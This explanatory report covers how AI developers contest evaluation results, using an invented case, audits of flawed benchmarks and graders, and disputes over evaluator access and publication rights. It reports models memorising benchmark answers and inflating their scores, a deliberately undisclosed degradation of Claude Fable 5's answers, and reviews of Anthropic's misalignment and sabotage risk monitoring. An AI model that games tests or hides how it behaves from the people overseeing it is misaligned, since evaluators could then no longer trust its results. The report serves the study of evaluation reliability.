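# How developers can dispute and appeal the results of AI evaluations

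## What counts as a verdict on an AI system, and what does it mean to contest one?

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, records what it does, judges the results and issues a result. Developers, the organisations that build AI systems, run many evaluations on their own products, but government institutes, testing companies, auditors and academics who keep public rankings run them too. The result can be a score, a grade, a pass or fail, or a finding that the system has a particular flaw. It becomes a verdict once the evaluator publishes it or somebody acts on it.

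People use verdicts to make decisions. A hospital choosing between two chatbots may buy the one with the better safety grade. Large developers also tie their release decisions to test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for firms that build highly capable models, describes the usual arrangement. A developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. If a model crosses it, the developer must add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed with training or deployment.

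A dispute is a developer's formal objection to a verdict, whoever decides it. An appeal is a dispute decided by someone other than the person or panel that reached the verdict.

### One test from start to finish

Many evaluations are automated, so software scores each answer instead of a person. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach for its scale and consistency, but warns that it can tempt evaluators to measure whatever is easy for a machine to score. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the United States' standards agency, divides the work into choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

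In this invented example, a company called Larch sells an AI agent that answers email for shops, and an evaluator called Weir tests whether the agent gives customers' private data to strangers. Weir writes 200 test items. In each one, a stranger emails a shop and asks, under some pretext, for a customer's details, and the agent should refuse. Weir's evaluation software, often called a harness, gives the agent the test items, a prompt with standing instructions, and two tools, one for searching the customer database and one for sending replies. The harness also records everything that happens.

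Language models do not behave the same way every time, so Weir runs each item three times, for a total of 600 trials. An automated grader, here a second language model with a written marking guide, reads each trial's transcript and marks it "safe" or "leak". An item passes only if the grader marks all three trials safe. The agent passes 186 of the 200 items, or 93 per cent. Weir had set the threshold at 95 per cent, so it publishes the label "Fail: high risk of data leakage".

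Larch could dispute any step of this, perhaps starting with the test items. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a good item as one where two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an answer. Its example of a bad item comes from a set of programming tasks called Terminal-Bench. If a task calls for a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the grader checks only one location, a competent agent can fail by saving it elsewhere. Suppose Larch finds that in four of the failed items the "stranger" wrote from the customer's own address on file, so the agent had good reason to answer. If Weir deletes those four items, the score is 186 out of 196, or 94.9 per cent, and the agent still fails. If Weir re-marks them as passes, the score is exactly 95 per cent and the agent passes.

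The evaluation software, or harness, can change a score even when the test items are sound. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older language model, LLaMA 65B, with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam. The scores differed because they came from different harnesses. The company that hosts a model for testing can also affect the score, for instance by running a compressed version of the model. The International Network advises evaluators to investigate any large gap between their results and those published by others.

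A developer can also dispute the prompt and tools used in a test. An agent is a model plus the software around it, and Anthropic points out that a test of an agent measures the two together. Suppose Larch ships its product with an instruction never to disclose personal data, and Weir left that instruction out. Larch would argue that Weir tested a product nobody sells. Weir might answer that shops can edit the instructions and some will delete that line. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what Weir set out to measure.

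An automated grader may misread a transcript or reach an absurd result by following its marking guide. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Weir also had to choose how to combine the grades. Suppose each of the 14 failed items went wrong in only one of its three trials. Then 586 of the 600 trials were safe, or 97.7 per cent, and an evaluator that averaged over trials would have passed the agent on the same transcripts. Weir's rule is stricter because the agent must succeed in all three trials of an item. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time on each attempt has about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The strict rule is easy to defend for a product that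 handles private data, but Larch can fairly ask whether Weir chose it before or after seeing the results.

If the 200 items are a random sample of the requests Weir could have written, a score of 93 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 89 to 96 per cent, a range that includes the 95 per cent pass mark. Larch can also ask why the pass mark is 95 and not 90. Finally, Larch can dispute the label "high risk of data leakage", which is someone's interpretation of the score and does not follow from the score alone.

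### Kinds of objection

Sorting objections by the step in dispute helps find errors, but sorting them by kind of complaint is more useful for ruling on them, because different kinds need different evidence. There are five main kinds.

Some objections are about facts. Weir may have tested last year's version of the agent, the database tool may have crashed halfway through, or the report may misprint a figure. If the evaluator kept records, they can usually settle these objections. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, the hosting provider, the version of the test code and all the settings. If the logs leave doubt, someone can rerun the test. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing and notes that it takes time and computing power, may require secrets that a company will not share,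 and never matches the first run exactly because the models are random.

A developer who objects to the method argues that the test was badly planned, even if the evaluator followed the plan. Logs can't settle that dispute. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test meant to detect the ability to make weapons, which may only detect general knowledge of microbiology. Judging that takes someone who understands both test design and biology. The Forum adds that a review of the method will not catch errors the evaluator made in carrying out the test, so a developer with both complaints needs both kinds of check.

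A third complaint is that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence. If Weir's label had read "unsafe for business use", Larch could accept every number and still object, because Weir tested only one task in one setting. In the Frontier Model Forum's matching procedure, called holistic review, a reviewer traces the argument from evidence to conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum designed all three checks for outsiders examining a developer's claims about its own model, but a developer can ask for the same checks on an evaluator's claims, since none of them depends on who made the claim.

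Larch may concede the leaks but argue that "high risk" overstates their severity, since in nine of the 14 failed items the agent revealed only the town where a customer lived. Such disputes are hard to resolve unless the evaluator has defined "high" in advance.

The last kind of dispute concerns disclosure rather than accuracy. An accurate report can still reveal a secret, such as a developer's confidential instructions to its model or an attack that works on a system already in use. The natural remedy is to remove the passage without changing the verdict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving developers narrowly defined redaction rights, while evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Without that statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction removed a trade secret or a damaging finding.

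### Channels

A developer can object before or after a verdict is published, and can take the objection to different people. In pre-publication review, the evaluator shows the developer a draft and gives it time to point out errors or confidential material. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage because nobody has relied on them yet, but the developer also has the most opportunity to pressure the evaluator in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends letting companies correct facts, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, under controls that stop them from unduly influencing the outcome. It also recommends including objections and the auditors' answers in the final record where appropriate.

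A right of reply lets the developer publish its answer alongside the verdict, but it only obliges the evaluator to print that answer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes somewhat further in discussing proposed private bodies that would check AI companies. Companies could respond to final findings with corrective action or reasoned disputes, and unresolved issues would stay visible in the record.

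In reconsideration, the evaluator that issued the verdict reviews it. Its staff know the test well, so the review is quick, but they have a reason to defend their own work. Under *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting evaluation results, every report would link to a form for challenging its claims and name the team that must respond, with published criteria and deadlines. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only five gave the public a way to send feedback or corrections.

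An appeal moves the decision to someone else, perhaps a standing panel or a second evaluator. Developers can also go beyond an appeal to courts and regulators, whose legal power does not depend on the evaluator's consent. They can compel a party to hand over documents or change a decision, though a judge may know little about how to grade a language model.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a process that uses several of these channels in order. Auditors question a developer's staff about AI-written research and code to check that a responsible human understands it. The staff see a draft report and may request corrections within a set time, and the auditors respond before publishing. Staff or their managers may then appeal to a separate review board, which looks at notes and recordings of the original session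 and usually meets both sides. The board may order a fresh audit by a new team, but the paper discourages this because the staff would have had extra time to prepare. Larch's case raises a similar problem, since if Larch has retrained its agent in the meantime, a new evaluation would not test the agent that failed.

### Outcomes, and what happens in the meantime

A dispute can end in a correction, a rerun of all or part of the test, an annotation beside the verdict, a withdrawal, or no change. Batzner and colleagues have worked out most of these outcomes for a shared public database of evaluation results, though they note that no dispute had yet arisen there. The database's maintainers never overwrite an entry, because other researchers may already have used it. They correct an entry by adding a new one and linking the two, and retract an entry by marking it as retracted, with a brief reason,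 and leaving it in place.

In their worked example of a contested result, an agent's developers complain that a public ranking used an outdated version of the test software. The maintainers keep the original result, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run on the current version. They decline to say which run is correct. That is sensible for an archive, since its users can compare the two entries themselves, but it would be less helpful to Larch because its customers want to know whether the agent passed.

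A verdict needs an interim status while a dispute over it is open. It may stay in force, be suspended until the dispute is decided, or be marked as contested by the developer. Bodkin and colleagues keep it in force. An audit under appeal has the status "Appeal Pending", and any limits it imposed continue unless the staff fix the problem or the board revises the finding.

The right choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A wrongful fail is an adverse verdict on a system that deserved a favourable one, and Larch may lose sales for as long as it stays in force, which could be three months. A wrongful pass is the opposite mistake, and it mostly harms other people, in this case the shops' customers. Suspending every contested fail would protect developers from wrongful fails but expose users to systems that deserved to fail. Developers also have little reason to dispute a pass, so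 Larch would probably not complain if Weir's grader overlooked 20 leaks.

The overturn rate, a common statistic, is the share of appeals that change the verdict. If developers bring 40 appeals and ten succeed, the rate is 25 per cent. Developers choose which verdicts to appeal, so this does not mean that a quarter of all verdicts were wrong. A very low rate might reflect careful testing, or a panel that always sides with the evaluator.

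### Developers and citizens

Most writing on "contestability" in AI is about people challenging decisions that an AI system made about them, such as a rejected job application or a refused benefit, rather than developers disputing evaluations of their systems. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in the planning of public space, is typical in that its procedures are for residents, who could ask for corrections to public documents, contest particular outputs, request a pause when a city uses a system beyond its agreed purpose, and in serious cases trigger an audit or a review of whether to shut the system down.

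A developer disputing a test of its model is in nearly the opposite position from the citizen, who typically knows little about the system and bears the harm personally. The developer usually knows more about the model than the evaluator does and can pay for lawyers and engineers, while the people a wrong decision would endanger may have no part in the dispute. Arguments that rest on the citizen's weakness therefore do not apply to companies.

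Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept decisions more readily when they have "a credible second look". His account of it has four parts, which also suit developers. The affected party needs notice of the decision and of how to challenge it, an impartial decider working to published deadlines, reasons that connect the facts to the stated criteria, and a remedy. Abiri adds that reviewers must have guaranteed access to the information they need, and that an appeal process which never changes anything is only a performance. For Larch, notice means hearing of the verdict and the deadline for objecting before its customers read the label, and impartiality means that someone outside Weir's testing team decides the appeal. The reasons would have to cover each of the four disputed items, and the remedy would have to change the label wherever Weir had published it.

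## How do automated evaluations of AI go wrong?

Larch's complaints about Weir's test are fictional, but researchers and developers have found and counted the same faults in real evaluations. The highest counts are for faulty test items.

### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks drawn from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Software then runs tests the model never sees, and the model passes only if every test passes. Many of the original tasks were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with engineers to review 1,699 of them. Three people reviewed each task, and 500 tasks were kept. Those 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

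The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified contained many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks, or about 82.

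The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the task description never mentioned. One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't contain that name, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent of the tasks, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

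Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 bad ones make up 16 per cent of the test, so a model that has never seen the answers can score at most roughly 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. But some models had seen the answers, which raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI got models from three developers, itself included, to reproduce fixes or task details from memory.

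OpenAI advised developers to move to a newer test of the same type, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a software filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, before two separate reviews. In one, AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, with a researcher making the final decision. In the other, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

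The best models were passing 80.3 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro by then. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests probably explain some of these passes, since the engineers often found tests that would accept an incomplete fix. Copying may explain some of the others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

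Written exams are simpler to mark than code, but the answer key can be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, ran its agents on the biology and chemistry questions and noticed some strange answers. Its experts then checked the text-only questions in those subjects. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29 per cent of them, give or take 3.7 points.

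FutureHouse blamed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam on the way its makers collected questions. They wanted questions that leading models could not answer, and a question with a wrong answer key easily meets that condition. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity’s Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* adds that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

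Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, responded with its own check and revised the exam's paper in September 2025. It reported an error rate of 18 per cent on a health-focused subset, or 25 per cent under a different way of counting expert disagreement. The exam's makers accepted that it contained errors but disputed how many, which depended partly on how many experts had to object before an answer counted as wrong.

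Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, made a much larger revision. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts examine all 2,500 questions, compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. Some faults were in the wording or in the explanation accompanying the answer, so a revision does not always mean that the official answer was wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

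Alibaba had an interest in higher scores, though more than one model's scores rose. Zhai and colleagues classed 689 questions as uncertain because experts still disagreed or because settling them would have taken knowledge the team lacked. An appeal panel would often be unable to settle these questions either.

### Errors in automated grading

When a task has no single correct answer, evaluators often use a language model to grade the tested system's work. The grader's prompt contains the task, the system's answer or a record of its actions, a marking guide, and sometimes a reference answer. The grader scores each criterion in a fixed format, and ordinary software combines the scores. Like the system it grades, the grader can give a different result on a second run.

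Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how often that happens with a method based on military wargames, where umpires have long had to rule on moves that have no right answer. In each of nine games, players proposed actions and stated their odds of success, the umpire set a target number for each action, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether it succeeded. Across the 378 actions, Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the umpire, so any change in outcome came from the ruling. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

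Graders were much less consistent when they had more freedom. When Gemini or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it within limits, running the same model again changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes. When the model set the target itself, a second run changed 14 to 16 per cent. Replacing one model with the other added only about 3 percentage points to that, a difference too small to confirm with nine games.

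A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the reversals went in both directions, so the total number of successes rose by only eight and hid most of the changes. Conclusions based on few rulings were fragile. One that depended on 15 rulings changed whenever Epstein reran a grader, while one that depended on 190 changed in only one of the reruns. The panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, so their answers gave no warning of this instability.

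Epstein measured how much rulings vary, not which ruling is right, and has not yet repeated the experiment on the grading of AI work. But if ordinary graders vary in the same way, a close verdict like Larch's, four items short of the pass mark, is unreliable. Rerunning a grader with a loose marking guide might close or widen that gap by chance, so a changed grade doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

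Graders also make mistakes that anyone can recognise by reading the record. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on 233 agent tasks and used a language model to score 4,096 of the runs, wholly or in part. Simple rules flagged 182 runs in which the grader had given credit despite weak evidence that any work was done, for example when an output file was missing. A second grader from a different developer read the full record of each flagged run and cancelled the credit in 143.

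In 86 of those 143 runs, the agent had repeated the same steps until it ran out of room, without finishing. In 26, the grader had mistaken the reference answer in its marking guide for the agent's answer. One model, asked to find odd values in a table, replied that there were none, and the grader praised it for identifying the two in the guide. In another 20, the agent had written text that looked like a command but hadn't run it. One such agent had to name the disease that killed a book's author and save the answer to a file. It never saved the file, but its developer might reasonably dispute that cancellation because the agent had named the right disease.

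To test the second grader, Liu and colleagues had human experts score 100 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first grader's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the corrected scores by 0.049. The sample was stratified by original score and other factors, so the average error may not have halved across the full results. The audit cancelled about 3.5 per cent of the scores that involved the grader. It covered only credit the grader had given, so it could lower scores but not raise them, even when the grader had wrongly failed an agent.

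### Filters between the evaluator and the model

An evaluation with good test items and a careful grader can still go wrong if something changes the model's answers before they reach the evaluator. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that screened users' requests. In its own apps, requests that touched on hacking or biology went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Users who asked for help with building advanced AI got no notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed the policy. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but its answers would be deliberately made worse, and the change was "not visible to the user".

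Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, complained that undisclosed filters prevented evaluators from knowing whether a model was unable to do a task or a filter had blocked it. Anthropic had estimated that the filters would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. But the problem remains for evaluators testing a model's skill at AI research, because most of their requests would be the kind the filters target.

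Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted, the company promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal. It explained that a visible filter takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be harder to evade. It had chosen hidden filters to release the model quickly while blocking few harmless requests by mistake.

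Even when a model's filters are visible, the evaluator must decide how to score a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56 per cent and came 94th. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score on the company's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92.

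Both GPQA scores are valid. The lower score reflects what a scientist would get from Fable 5 alone, and the higher score reflects what a customer gets from two models under one name. A developer could fairly object if an evaluator presented the lower score as a measure of what the model knows, but the higher score is an equally poor measure of that.

### A worked example: "The Illusion of Thinking"

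In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

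Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" reported that models' accuracy fell to zero on puzzles past a certain size. Near that size, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The paper presented this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a rebuttal titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The rebuttal argued that some of the puzzles had no solution, that the models had run out of space to write their answers, and that asking for a program instead of a list of moves would have given a different result.

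The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. Apple used a three-person boat for the larger River Crossing puzzles, which makes them impossible to solve with six or more pairs. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero. But impossible puzzles can't explain all the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

The objection about space was partly right. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and at roughly ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, the list would far exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, so a failure at that size isn't evidence about reasoning. Some models also stopped early and wrote that the full list would be too long, which the simulator scored as an ordinary failure. But the models were also failing at around ten disks, where the list needs only about 10,000 tokens.

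A mathematical error in the rebuttal hid this gap. The rebuttal assumed five tokens per move but calculated the answer's length as growing with the square of the number of moves. By that formula, a model would run out of tokens at about seven or eight disks, close to where the failures began. The length actually grows in proportion to the number of moves, so at five tokens per move, a list for 13 disks would fit. The model's reasoning also uses tokens, which lowers the true limit, but Apple had found that the models left much of their token allowance unused.

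Lawsen's third objection relied on a different test from Apple's. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did well in a few trials. This showed that the models knew the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but Apple had tested whether they could carry out a long series of steps without a mistake. Lawsen later explained that he had written the rebuttal as a joke and that it contained errors, but by then many people had shared it as a serious refutation.

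Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles that summer in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. Those versions are easier than they sound because the boat must hold at least four people, so two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could answer in stages. These results supported the complaint about unsolvable puzzles but weakened the one about limited space for answers.

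### Which errors developers notice

Developers are good at finding errors that count against them. They can read their model's failed answers one by one, they have engineers who can tell a faulty test from a wrong answer, and they know which filters were running. OpenAI chose the tasks for its first audit based on what its own model had failed. Errors are harder for a developer to find when the evaluator keeps the test items or the marking guide secret, because the developer may see only a low score.

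Someone other than the developer usually has to look for errors that favour the developer. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers of the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, since they had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human programmer would. Still, a customer who took a score of 60 per cent to mean that an agent could finish 60 per cent of such jobs would expect too much.

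Evaluators' own checks can have the same bias when they start from questions that models failed, and the resulting corrections tend to push scores up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged a multiple-choice question for hand-checking only if at most one model had answered it correctly. This uncovered two wrong answer keys, but it would miss any wrong key that several models matched. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, had every question reviewed at first, then sent only those that no model had solved back to their writers for a final check.

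Memorised answers are the hardest problem for outsiders to confirm, because only the developer can search its own training data. Developers do sometimes report errors in their own favour. OpenAI published evidence that GPT-5.2 had memorised fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and included evidence against Anthropic's and Google's models on the same page.

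## What can an AI developer do today when it disagrees with an outside evaluator?

A developer that finds a mistake in an outside evaluation usually has nobody to appeal to. It can use any rights in the contract it signed before the test and, after publication, try to draw public attention to its objections. Some laws give developers additional rights, and several proposals would create appeal panels, but the leading developers have so far worked out their disagreements in draft reports and blog posts.

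### Choosing and paying the evaluator

No outsider can examine an unreleased model without the developer's consent, so a developer can influence the verdict before any test begins. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR much the same access as its own employees. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic asks for evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong and who are independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it for money or operations.

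That last condition is hard to meet when the developer pays. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) notes that in September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning that Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work and acknowledged in its announcement that evaluation should not be funded this way. METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, is better placed. An evaluator with that much funding can risk displeasing a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

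Government testers also need the developer's permission. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. The American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through voluntary agreements with developers, as Tech Policy Press notes. The White House completed a wider voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in the summer of 2026, but according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only the participating companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework gives those companies a way to contest a result.

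### Clauses on publication

Once the evaluator has access, the contract determines what the developer may do with a draft. The mildest clause lets the developer comment, and the strongest lets it block publication. Redaction rights fall in between, and they differ in how much the developer may remove and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing.

METR worked under at least three sets of terms in 2026. The first covered a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and URIBurner's summary of the study, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), sets out what they could do at each stage. The second covered *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment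 here means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. The third covered METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk of AI speeding up AI research.

| Work | What the company could do before publication | What readers learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Redact claims drawn from its own material; withdraw without any public record; read the final draft about a week ahead, with no right to approve it | METR marked the places where redacted information mattered to its conclusions |
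| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact any part, or veto the whole review | Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed |
| Research automation review, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |

A veto can distort the public record even if readers never see a company use one. If Larch's contract with Weir had included a veto, Larch could have blocked the "Fail" label, and its customers would never have learned that a test took place. Readers of the October review know that Anthropic allowed its publication, but they can't tell how many reviews, of Anthropic or any other company, were vetoed. The right to withdraw from the pilot causes the same problem. METR would have treated a company that left as one that had never participated,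 so the four companies in the published study may not be the only ones that started.

The November terms are better for readers because they limit the developer to removing information and let the evaluator disclose the removal. But nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a developer could still use this clause to remove most of the evidence for a finding while leaving the finding in place.

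### The talks that Reuters described

Developers and evaluators normally negotiate such terms in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) gave a first account of those negotiations. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

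The talks had already shifted by the time the story appeared. According to Stan's summary of the Reuters account, the two sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

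Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and sign off reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say so when the cuts were large.

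Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the terms of the October review. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, but a week after the Reuters story, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic didn't use the veto, so its reply may have described its practice rather than the formal terms. The review also began under older terms, which METR expected to change. Even so, an evaluator is in a weaker position than Anthropic's reply implied if the developer can block publication.

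According to Stan, one contract seen by Reuters stated that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If the contract is accurate, developers have accepted much looser terms elsewhere.

### Why trade secrets and evidence of risk overlap

The companies worry partly that an embedded evaluator's staff could learn how one company trains its models and take that knowledge to a rival. Reuters reported two precautions under discussion: having the company's employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would hurt evaluators, because few people have the necessary skills and comparing companies is one of the most useful things an outsider can do.

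A harder problem arises because the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains examples. One step in its argument is that the company's training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. To check that, a reader needs to know how Anthropic trains its models, which a competitor would also like to know. Another step depends on how well Anthropic monitors its models, and a full description of the monitoring could help someone evade it.

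Evaluators can examine such redactions individually. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR worked from the unredacted text and assessed five redactions planned for the public version, four of them to protect intellectual property. Readers of the review at least have an outsider's opinion on whether the missing passages mattered.

The companies have a reasonable case for some control. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It sees evaluators as a solution because they can examine the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Without protection against leaks, a company would probably show evaluators less, and their verdicts would get worse. New evaluators also make mistakes, which a developer can catch in pre-publication review.

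The evaluators' best argument is that nobody yet knows how to do these evaluations reliably. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Two competent evaluators can therefore disagree about the same private evidence, and a reader who sees only their conclusions cannot judge between them. Withholding the evidence would also hurt a developer that was wrongly failed, since outside experts could not defend it.

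These arguments support narrower powers than the companies reportedly sought. A company can protect its secrets through redaction and point out errors by commenting on the draft. A veto would also let it suppress correct and harmless findings, which neither argument justifies.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues shows what a developer can change in a draft. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After Anthropic commented on the draft before publication,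 METR clarified some wording and improved a point of methodology but kept the criticism.

Part of that criticism rests on examples that Anthropic included in its internal report but withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders have to take METR's word for this, and Anthropic could not rebut it in detail without releasing the examples. Only Anthropic can release them, so it would have little ground for complaining that readers had heard only one side.

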